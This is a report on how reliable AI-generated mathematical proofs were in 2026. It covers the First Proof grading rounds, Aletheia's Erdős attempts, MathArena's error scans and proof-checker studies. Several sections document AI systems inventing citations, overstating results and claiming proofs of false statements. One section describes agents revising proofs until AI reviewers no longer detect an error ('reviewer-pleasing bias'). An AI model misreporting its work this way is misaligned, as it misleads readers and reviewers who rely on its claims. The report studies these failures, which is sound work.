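Because Padhi lacked training, he looked for things he could test without understanding the whole argument. He compared results with numbers known from other sources, tried new software on solved problems first, and ran computations that should fail, to check that they did. For example, after Claude built a chain of five reductions, Padhi ran a twenty-line script that compared the end result with seven exact values, and all seven agreed. In another part of the project, a sign error corrupted two days of output before he found it.

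This works best when a computer can confirm the answer. One of Padhi's problems concerns Chomp, a game played on a rectangular bar of chocolate. Players take turns biting off a square together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. The first player can win on any bar larger than a single square, but usually only one opening bite wins. Zeilberger had asked for a bar with at least three winning opening bites. Padhi gives one with 10 rows and 42 columns and lists the three bites, which anyone can check by writing a program.

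Other results in the paper depend on proofs written out over pages of prose. Agreement with seven values, or many more, does not show that these proofs are complete, and no specialist appears to have confirmed them in public. Padhi writes that without supervision the model would have produced "a confident and substantially incorrect document". His precautions make the paper more trustworthy than most of its kind, but a person still needs to read the proofs.

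### An amateur proof that held up

Price had better luck in April 2026. He was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics, and was giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.4 Pro to see what it would produce. After a single prompt, it gave an answer to problem 1196 that "looked like a right solution", he told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). He did not know the problem's history. He sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts.

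The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each number a in the set gets a score of 1/(a log a). Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if all the numbers are large, their scores cannot add up to much more than 1. The best earlier result, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, gave an upper bound of about 1.399.

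The new proof starts from a large number and repeatedly divides it by randomly chosen factors. For example, 12 might lead to 4, then 2, then 1. Each number in such a chain divides all the numbers before it, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of reaching each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the starting points and factors are chosen well, the probability of reaching each member is close to its score, and the bound follows.

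Lichtman said the model's raw text was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao shortened the proof. In May, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presented it with several further results. Price, Lichtman and Tao are among the paper's eight authors. The company Math Inc. has formalised a version in Lean. The result is now as secure as any in the report so far, although the person who obtained the first proof could not check it.

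Price admits he was no more able to verify his proof than a typical non-specialist. But his proof was short and had one central idea, Lichtman had spent years on closely related questions, and Barreto knew whom to ask. Fukui's proof took sixty pages and addressed a problem with a long record of failed proofs, and the reviewer had no particular reason to think his would succeed.

Price and Barreto have also been wrong in public. Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem an AI model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked others to search the literature more carefully. A Lean check would not have caught this mistake, because Lean does not check whether a result is new.

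### Papers nobody intends to read

Proofs have become much longer since then. In May 2026, Castelvecchi reported that AI models could write proofs of three or four pages at most. By the time Quanta Magazine published *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, in August or later, the mathematician Thomas Bloom was seeing many papers of 100 to 200 pages. Bloom runs the website where Price and Barreto post their solutions. He said that some people have an AI model generate a proof, check it and write the paper, and that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

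Bloom names none of these papers, so readers cannot tell how many are wrong. He does not object to amateurs. One of the most active contributors to his site, Wouter van Doorn, works for a customer service company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics. Van Doorn takes ideas from AI models, simplifies them and writes proofs that he says are easier to read than the originals. Bloom worries that many others lack the background to do this and post the output anyway.

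Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that several editors of mathematics journals could tell "horror stories" about such papers, and that it takes a lot of time to find out whether a convincing AI-written paper contains a mistake. Some editors now judge papers by their appearance. Fukui writes that journals rejected other papers of his in 2026 without review, sometimes because they suspected that AI had written the text. He thinks some of their criticisms were fair, but none of these editors had checked the mathematics.

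Nobody seems to have counted how many long AI-written proofs non-specialists submit to journals and websites, or worked out what share are correct. Editors' impressions are good evidence that these papers are a burden, but weak evidence of how many there are.

Buzzard no longer reads informal mathematics written by AI models. On 11 July 2026 a colleague sent him a 12-page PDF containing a counterexample, and Buzzard replied at once that he wanted all of it in Lean. Four hours later the colleague wrote back that Claude Fable had formalised it. Fukui had needed months to follow the same advice for a proof that was five times as long and turned out to have a gap.

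## First Proof: how often an AI's finished proof is wrong

Buzzard's refusal to read AI-written proofs makes most sense if many of them are wrong. The best evidence of how many are wrong comes from First Proof, a project where mathematicians give AI systems problems whose solutions they have found but not published, then read the systems' proofs. It held three rounds in 2026, and the public models did better each time.

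### February 2026

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems. Each was a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a larger one, and its author had a proof of at most five pages. The team posted encrypted solutions and gave anyone about a week to try the problems. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the experiment, explains that most mathematical tests of AI use contest questions, which are unlike research, and that it was still unclear how well AI systems did on research problems without an expert's help.

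The team had first tried the problems on the best public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models could produce confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. A sketch of the proof for another problem was in the archives of a team member's website, but the models still could not fill in the gaps.

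OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted the results on 14 February, the day the solutions came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians almost immediately pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. By 20 February, OpenAI had accepted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its proof for problem 2 was wrong. It thought at least five proofs were probably correct, and several others were still under review. In mid-March, Howlett (2026) also put the number at five in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

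Experts took up to six days to overturn a proof that OpenAI's own researchers had believed, and about a month to reach a fairly settled count. Google's system Aletheia seemed to have solved six problems, but in March experts still disagreed about one of them. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check.

OpenAI's model had human help in achieving its success rate of five out of ten. Staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts.

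### June 2026

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, for which the organisers ran the systems themselves and hired referees. Each of the ten new problems had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another expert had checked. The team tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times, partly to check earlier answers. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and one each from UCLA and Princeton. Every system had 24 hours and one attempt, without human help.

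Thirty experts met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the submissions, which carried animal names so that only the editors knew which system had written them. Two or three referees read each one and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor or major revisions, or a reject. A mathematical gap called for only minor revisions if the referees would trust a competent colleague to repair it without checking the repair themselves. The editors then settled on one verdict for each submission. A correct proof passed even if it was badly written or left out citations.

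ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, so there were 39 submissions. Seventeen passed and 22 (56 percent) failed, of which three needed major revisions and nineteen were rejected. Six of ProofCouncil's nine submissions passed, as did five of ten from ChatGPT, five of ten from the UCLA harness, and one from the Princeton harness, though its developers reported faults during the run. *IMProofBench* (2025) gives a similar figure for a slightly older model, estimating that GPT-5.4 completely solved 49 percent of a separate set of 77 research-level questions.

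Abouzaid and colleagues describe five failed submissions that stated they were partial, although one then continued as if the problem were solved. Half of the other 34 submissions failed. Abouzaid and colleagues mention no such statement in any of ChatGPT's five failures. OpenAI's prompt may have contributed to this, because it included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved".

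ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117 in total. Thirty referees worked for two days, a total of sixty days of expert time, or about a day and a half for each submission of at most twelve pages. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading such answers "a painful, thankless task" in an interview for *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

### How the rejected proofs failed

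The systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, often giving a citation instead of an argument. For problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author that was essentially the statement it had to prove. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

On problem 5, about an equation with random noise, ChatGPT cited a real result but overstated it. The source shows that a property holds "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with probability zero. ChatGPT wrote that it holds everywhere, which removed the problem's main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have had trouble isolating this error. ChatGPT's conclusion was true, and ProofCouncil proved it by a new method that impressed the referees.

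Problem 3 shows how a system can go wrong by claiming too much. It concerns biased coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. On average, the coins that land heads have a total weight of p. The task is to find every p for which this total reaches p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. With p = 0.6 and two coins of weight 1/2, the total reaches 0.6 only if both land heads, which has probability 0.36, so 0.6 fails. Similar examples rule out everything between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

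The inequality may hold for every p up to 1/3, but the mathematicians who set the problem had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both claimed to prove it for the whole range. Each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers, but the papers did not contain them. Referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas, and a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's would imply a form of an open conjecture. Only ProofCouncil's submission passed, though it proved the inequality only for particular fractions, such as 1/5 and 2/7, rather than for the whole range.

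Some errors were much easier to see. The Princeton harness's answer to problem 4, which concerns four-dimensional boxes, had two false inequalities on its first page. Multiplying every length by c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Scaling a box up or down far enough therefore reverses each inequality, so neither can hold for boxes of every size.

When referees disagreed, it was usually about how serious a flaw was. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 depended on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature. The fact was not in the literature, but the referees thought it was probably true and spent a long time on ideas for proving it. They debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. One referee placed ChatGPT's answer to problem 10 between rejection and major revisions.

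Borderline pass-or-fail judgements affect the scores. Howlett gave ProofCouncil six or seven out of ten and ChatGPT four or five. Castelvecchi gave ProofCouncil six in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026).

### October 2026

The third round used problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages, and another thirty experts graded the answers on 8 and 9 October. This time a wrong answer could lose points. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the scores and the grading scale. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for declining to answer, and answers scoring 0.5 or more counted as correct.

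| Round | System | Correct, out of ten problems |
|---|---|---|
| February | Public models, in the organisers' trials | 2 |
| February | OpenAI's unreleased model, with some human help | about 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ProofCouncil | 6, with one problem unanswered |
| June | UCLA harness | 5 |
| June | Princeton harness | 1 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 |
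| October | MerLean, an academic harness | 4 |
| October | Siege, from Anthropic | 3, with five problems declined |
| October | Humanize, built on an open-weight model | 0 |

First Proof (2026) added in its announcement of the results that each problem was solved by at least one system, and that GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36. It also said ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the previous round. That implies seven in June, perhaps because the organisers thought it would probably have solved the problem on which it failed to run.

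These figures are rough because the problems changed from round to round and ten is few. Even if the October problems were a random sample from some larger collection, seven correct answers out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The improvement since February is still too large to dismiss, particularly as ProofCouncil reached nine using GPT-6 Astra and other new models.

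Penalizing wrong answers did not eliminate them. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems, but two of the five answers it submitted fell short. The next round is due in January 2027.

### Seven hundred open problems

Somebody already knew a solution to every First Proof problem. People who post AI-written proofs often prefer open problems, which may have no short proof. In December 2025, before the first round, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's Erdős site. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures along with the successes, on Tao's advice.

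Aletheia's checker, which reads proofs written in ordinary prose, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 (68.5 percent) fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 were vacuous because they answered a version of the problem Erdős had not intended.

For five of the remaining thirteen problems, Aletheia had found a solution in the literature. For another four, it had produced a correct proof of its own, but people later found that somebody had already solved the problem. Its results on the last four appeared to be new, though two of them settled only part of the problem. Feng and colleagues thought that none of these four results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

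The vacuous answers are a fidelity problem, although no Lean was involved. Aletheia did not have the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often used another legitimate meaning of a technical term. In other cases the problem contained a mistake. Erdős misstated problem 75 in one of his papers, and the site copied it accurately. Aletheia correctly solved the misstated question, which was non-trivial.

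Finding earlier solutions took the team longer than checking the proofs. At one stage they had nine apparently new results, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts searched the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives an intermediate count of five. It also cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia merely located, and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

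The graders could not always agree on what counted as a proof. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051, which justified an important step by "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted this and the fifth marked the answer incorrect. They argued but could not agree, and in the paper they used the output of another run instead.

The 68.5 percent figure is for one system a year ago, and most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant fields. Even so, it gives authors reason to be wary of relying on a model to check its own work, because Aletheia's checker had approved all 137 flawed answers.

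### From test scores to posted papers

Many tests of mathematical AI use questions with a single correct answer, often a number, so that a computer can mark them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) mentions one with 100 research-level questions of this kind. In June, ChatGPT reached the right conclusion on problem 5 by a faulty argument, which would have earned full marks on such a test. On problem 8, a yes-or-no question, three systems argued for the correct answer but none proved it. Because the doubt about an unread proof is whether its argument is sound, only a test in which somebody reads the argument can provide a relevant error rate.

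The need for people to read the proofs also limits such tests. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticizes First Proof for being small and depending on manual grading. Mathematicians also chose the First Proof problems because they could be solved in a few pages, whereas Bloom sees AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages.

An error rate depends on the problems as much as on the model. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and asked for solutions in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent, and the others solved none. If GPT-6 Astra had written a finished-looking proof for every problem, 97 percent of its proofs would have been wrong, compared with 30 percent on the October problems of First Proof. The Lean requirement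 may explain part of the difference, but most of these problems were too hard for the model.

Nobody knows which problems people tried before posting their papers, or how many attempts they threw away. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Some authors check a proof for weeks and discard it if they find a gap, so their error rate should be lower than the one First Proof measured. Others post whatever the model returns, and their error rate could be much higher.

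Counting retractions does not give the error rate either. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three proofs withdrawn and fourteen repaired within four days of OpenAI's October release, but this count includes only the errors people had found by then.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to find

The remaining errors are likely to be harder to see, because harnesses run proofs past AI checkers before any person reads them, leaving only the errors that the checkers fail to detect. In the February round, Aletheia produced one invalid and one valid answer to problem 7. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the fatal error in the invalid answer as highly concealed and reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting it precisely. Before the researchers could test their checker on that error, they had to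 cut a second proof that depended on it and state a convention that experts in the field take for granted.

Human experts may have less trouble. In June, they found most of the stronger systems' errors where an experienced referee looks first, at the hardest step or in a step justified by a citation. But they cannot treat a brilliant first half of a paper as strong evidence that the second half is sound. Johannes Schmitt, one of ProofCouncil's developers, told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*) that models combine subtle, original ideas with basic errors in a way that virtually no trained mathematician would.

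First Proof cannot measure how hard the errors are to find, because a proof counts as correct if all its referees miss its error. Nobody has published how long each error took to find, either.

If fewer proofs are wrong but their errors are subtler, those errors would have to be much harder to spot to cancel out the benefit. For example, a reader might miss one wrong proof in ten and never reject a correct one. If 70 of 100 proofs are wrong, the reader accepts 7 wrong ones and 30 correct ones, so about 19 percent of the accepted proofs are wrong. If only 30 of 100 are wrong, the reader accepts 3 wrong ones and 70 correct ones, and the share falls to about 4 percent. It would return to 19 percent only if the reader missed more than half of the wrong proofs.

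This calculation covers only the share of proofs that are wrong, but cheap models also increase the number of proofs. If the error rate falls from 70 to 30 percent while people post ten times as many proofs, there will be more than four times as many wrong ones to find.

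## Searching published papers for errors with an AI model

If people post more wrong proofs than experts have time to find, an AI model might help look for them. In October 2026 a group at ETH Zurich reported using one to check for errors in the main theorems of 793 arXiv papers.

### The MathArena study

MathArena is a project that tests AI models on mathematics. For the project's *Searching for errors in mathematical papers with GPT-6.1 Sol*, Jasper Dekoninck, Tim Gehrunger and three colleagues asked an OpenAI model to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded the error by severity. Gehrunger describes the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

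| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% (234 papers) | 60.58% (83 papers) |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.90% (183) | 21.90% (30) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% (200) | 16.06% (22) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% (39) | 1.46% (2) |
| All papers | 656 | 137 |

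Many edge cases are probably of little interest. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* tests models on randomly chosen conjectures. One model refuted a conjecture about networks with a network of a single point, and labelled this a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who made the conjecture had presumably ruled out such cases without saying so.

People can often check an explicit counterexample without trusting the model, as they did with the Jacobian conjecture. Earlier scans produced results that were harder to confirm. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated system over more than 37,000 arXiv papers. The system wrote full referee reports and found errors in papers from three centuries, including seven works by Leonhard Euler. An expert still has to decide whether a report's objection to a step in a proof is right.

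The measured rate of major errors fell from 5.95 to 1.46 percent, but the second figure represents only two papers in a sample of 137, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent. If the rate had stayed at 5.95 percent, the team would have expected about eight such papers, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been about 1 percent. So the rate probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The other rows are better evidence that something changed. The share of papers with a counterexample of any kind fell from 64 to 39 percent, which is hard to attribute to chance.

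Gehrunger offers two explanations. He thinks it more likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this before posting, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. The other explanation is that more of the recent papers were partly written by AI models, and GPT-6.1 Sol may be worse at spotting mistakes in AI-generated arguments. Over a quarter of arXiv papers from August and September acknowledged AI use. The two samples may also have differed in subject matter.

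Only the first explanation is good news for readers, but either would make the model's count a worse measure of how many errors remain. If every author removed exactly the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol can find, the model would find none, however many others were left. Comparing papers that disclose AI use with papers that don't would help to tell the explanations apart, as would having specialists read a sample of the papers in which the model found no errors.

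### Errors that a search for counterexamples misses

Searching for counterexamples cannot detect a broken proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has none. It would have missed the error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. It would also have missed the error in ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 in the June round of First Proof, where the conclusion was true but the argument overstated a published result. The method can also miss a false theorem if its counterexamples are hard to find. It took decades for anyone to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

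This matters more for AI-written proofs than for most papers, because someone who posts one has often tested the claim on small cases first, as Padhi did. Such testing rules out many false theorems but doesn't remove errors in the argument.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, includes a test called MathErrataBench that covers more kinds of error. It consists of 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known faults, most of them taken from corrections authors made in later versions. The faults include proof steps that do not follow, lemmas used outside their conditions and algorithms that lack a promised guarantee. Nearly a third are overclaims, where the paper states more than it shows. *K2-Horizon* points out that MathArena examined only main results, so its search would have missed many such errors. If the major errors MathArena reported are real,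 1.46 percent is best read as a minimum for its sample.

### How well models resist false claims

BrokenArXiv, another MathArena project, tests whether models refuse to prove false statements, as they should. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to try to prove claims that a recent paper has refuted, such as disproved conjectures. One question is about the probability that two randomly chosen elements of a group give the same result when combined in either order. The model has to try to prove that this probability is exactly 1/17 for some finite group with an odd number of elements where the order sometimes matters, but no such group exists.

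An answer scores 3 points for stating that the claim is false and 2 for admitting that the proof is incomplete or that it changed the statement. It scores 1 for changing the statement without saying so, and 0 for claiming a proof. A model that always admitted its proof was incomplete would therefore score 66.7 percent.

When BrokenArXiv began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. On the August questions, GPT-6 Astra never did so in 168 answers. It identified the statement as false in 77 and reported finding no proof in the other 91. Other models are less reliable. On the October questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 58.0 percent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8 percent, both less than a model would score by always answering that it could not find a proof.

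These scores measure how often a model writes a false proof when asked to prove a false statement, not how often it would accept a false proof that somebody else wrote. BrokenArXiv also has no wrong proofs of true statements. Models may refuse most readily on problems they can solve, where refusal is least needed. An older test, *BrokenMath* (2025), found that models were more likely to accept a false statement when they struggled with the original problem.

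### How well models check proofs

Small tests of proof checking have given encouraging results. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received deliberately flawed proofs about differential equations and rejected all of them. There were only four such trials, and a planted error may be easier to spot than one a model makes while trying to prove something.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tested GPT-5.4 on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof's February round, of which 11 were correct and 10 were wrong. When the model read each proof as a whole, it passed 8.33 of the correct proofs and missed the error in 2.33 of the wrong ones, averaged over three trials. Two of the wrong proofs were especially deceptive because they made false claims look rigorous in areas where the model's knowledge was weak.

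A stricter procedure caught all ten. It requires the model to write out each step in more detail and give a proof or a precise source for every outside fact. If the model cannot do this for even one step, the whole proof fails. The procedure passed eight of the 11 correct proofs and failed the other three over conventions that specialists leave unstated. It failed one of these because certain numbers might be zero, although experts in that field assume they are positive.

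Ten wrong proofs are too few to show that the procedure rarely misses an error. A checker that misses one wrong proof in five would still catch all ten about 11 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws, but the proofs and the discussion of them were already online, so its training data may have included the answers.

The system in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) also divides the work. It rewrites a proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and checks them one at a time. On competition problems, it found about 90 percent of the wrong steps, similar to a single reading of the whole proof. On 100 arXiv papers, which are longer and harder and contained 109 known errors, it found clearly more errors than the single reading did.

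The same system can check a proof several times and reject it if any run finds an error. This catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. If each run wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct proofs, and the runs are independent, eight runs will reject about a third of them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms in other fields. For all but two of the systems tested, a panel judged fewer than 9 percent of the objections to clean copies of astrophysics papers clearly false. Some systems had higher rates on machine-learning papers, up to about 23 percent. No comparable figure seems to exist for long mathematical proofs.

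### How a wrong proof gets past its checker

These tests give a checker a finished proof once. In practice, people and programs often revise a proof until the checker stops objecting.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system of the same name, in which some AI agents write a report and others review it. The report is final only when every reviewer has approved it. When the writing agent cannot repair a flawed argument, its revisions sometimes lead to a version that is still wrong but in which the reviewers no longer detect the error. Zheng and colleagues call this "reviewer-pleasing bias". They report that it is relatively rare, and that people also find the resulting arguments tricky to untangle. At other times, the agents keep revising and rejecting the report while the reasoning gets worse.

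The writing agent does not have to intend any deception. Suppose a reviewer passes a wrong proof 10 percent of the time, and the agent submits ten different wrong versions in turn. If each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A reader who sees only the approved version cannot tell how many earlier versions the reviewer rejected. An amateur who pastes a chatbot's objections back into the conversation until no more appear is repeating the same cycle of review and revision by hand.

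A wrong proof sometimes passes its first check because the writer and the checker make the same mistake. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both accepted it. It adds that a checker's failure to refute a claim does not certify it. Two copies of the same model are the clearest example of this shared risk, since both may get the same theorem wrong. Models from different companies probably share fewer mistakes, but they were trained on much of the same literature.

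A second checker adds less the more its mistakes overlap with the first's. If two checkers each pass 10 percent of wrong proofs, 1 percent will get past both when their mistakes are independent, and 10 percent will when the same proofs fool both. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between. Checks that don't rely on a model's memory help more, such as looking up a cited theorem in its source, computing an example, or having Lean check the steps.

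### What it means when a proof passes

Most of the proofs that a good checker passes can still be wrong if few of the proofs it receives are right. Suppose people post 1,000 claimed proofs of hard open problems, and 2 percent are right. That rate is plausible, since GPT-6 Astra solved only 3 percent of the open Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Suppose also that the checker passes 95 percent of right proofs and 10 percent of wrong ones.

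Of the 20 right proofs, 19 pass. Of the 980 wrong ones, 98 pass. So 117 proofs pass in total, and the chance that any one of them is right is

19 / (19 + 98) ≈ 0.16.

A proof that passes is about eight times as likely to be right as it was before, but it is still probably wrong. The general formula, where p is the share of proofs that are right and the checker passes a fraction s of right proofs and f of wrong ones, is

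chance that a passed proof is right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Even if the checker passed all 20 right proofs, the answer would rise only to 17 percent. The number of wrong proofs it passes and the quality of the proofs it receives matter far more, so the table varies those two and keeps s at 95 percent.

| Share of claims that are right | If 10% of wrong proofs pass | If 1% of wrong proofs pass |
|---|---|---|
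| 2% | 16% | 66% |
| 30% | 80% | 98% |
| 70% | 96% | over 99% |

The bottom row uses GPT-6 Astra's success rate on First Proof's October problems. The same checker is therefore useful for a short lemma that a strong model can usually prove, but its approval is weak evidence for a claimed solution of a famous problem. The checkers tested so far may also be worse than the one in the example. If a checker had GPT-5.4's rates on the 21 First Proof proofs, and 2 percent of claims were right, a proof that passed would have about a 6 percent chance of being right.

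When Aletheia attempted the Erdős problems, about two-thirds of the answers its checker passed were fundamentally flawed.

A second, independent checker of the same quality would raise the 16 percent to about 65 percent. If the second checker made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 16 percent. Shared mistakes are a problem for any journal that relies on an AI check, because many authors will have run the same model on their papers before submitting them.

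### The argument about AI refereeing

Zheng and colleagues estimate that an AI system can produce a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while a human expert may take days to verify it. In *Hostages*, an essay on the future of the profession, the Uruguayan mathematician Mordecki (2026) concludes that refereeing AI-written papers without AI is not feasible. Gehrunger recommends that authors run an AI check on every manuscript before posting it, and on their older papers.

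The base-rate example supports part of this case. The checker rejects 883 of the 1,000 proofs, and only one of those is right, so a rejection is much stronger evidence than a pass. Experts who read only the proofs that pass would have 117 to read instead of 1,000. An editor short of referees could reasonably use rejections to decide what not to send out. Whoever wrote the one right proof would have a legitimate complaint, particularly if the rejection resulted from an unstated convention. An editor could reduce this harm by passing on the specific objection and letting the author answer it.

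The case against AI refereeing is that it may lend unread proofs too much credibility. Zheng and colleagues, who built AI reviewers themselves, think these tools are good at checking local logic and finding algebraic slips and missing citations. But they warn that the tools cannot judge a paper's depth or significance, and that relying on them too heavily could reduce refereeing to mechanical verification. A human referee who accepts a proof has usually also understood its main idea and can explain it to others. If the only referee is a model, the paper may enter the literature approved but unread. Readers may trust it more than they should, especially as mathematicians tend to associate careful typesetting with careful reasoning.

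Some mathematicians object to using the models at all, for reasons other than their error rates. In the comments on Gehrunger's post, a reader who signs as JPQ urged colleagues to avoid the models because of AI companies' effects on society and the environment and their treatment of the mathematical community.

Most of the practical disagreement is about whether AI checks should replace a human reader or assist one. The evidence for assistance is stronger. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who tested Google's system, gave it an open question about finite groups. It produced a proof, and an AI reviewer found a flaw in it. Lackenby read both and saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" in the rejected proof. The review showed him the gap, which he knew how to fill. The system then wrote up a complete proof, which he revised and generalised. Automatic rejection would have discarded a proof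 that an expert could save. Lackenby thinks the system works best when the user knows the area.

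## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts with a warning that some might contain mistakes, although it is much better placed to check a proof than a non-specialist author because it employs research mathematicians. Two months earlier, it had released a much smaller batch, which it had checked more thoroughly.

### Ten results in August

The earlier batch came out on 1 August and contained ten results by an internal version of Astra, which was then OpenAI's next major model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments using about $2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model produced a Lean certificate for each one. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model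 Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026) gives the total length as 249 pages. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but did not claim human authorship.

The complaints that followed were about credit, and the critics interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* did not dispute the proofs. One of the ten results lowers the limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said its proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI presented as its own. He thought the company was doing this deliberately and that it pointed to research misconduct.

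Another result is that at least one group is not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a certain way. OpenAI had announced that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and some colleagues found that the key step in this result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He blamed OpenAI's publicity more than its mathematicians, who he thought had done their best to cite the right work. The company later changed the wording of its announcement and promised small updates to the paper.

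Lean could not have prevented this dispute, because it does not check who first thought of an argument. Missing citations also make a proof harder to check, because a reader who doesn't know that a step comes from a 2016 paper can't compare the two versions and has to work through the step from scratch.

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that OpenAI also did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

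### How OpenAI made the October manuscripts

On 28 August OpenAI began training another internal model. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the pace had surprised the company's mathematicians. OpenAI began consulting an independent group of advisers at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to tell the rest of the field.

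The release two weeks later covered 372 problems or groups of related problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

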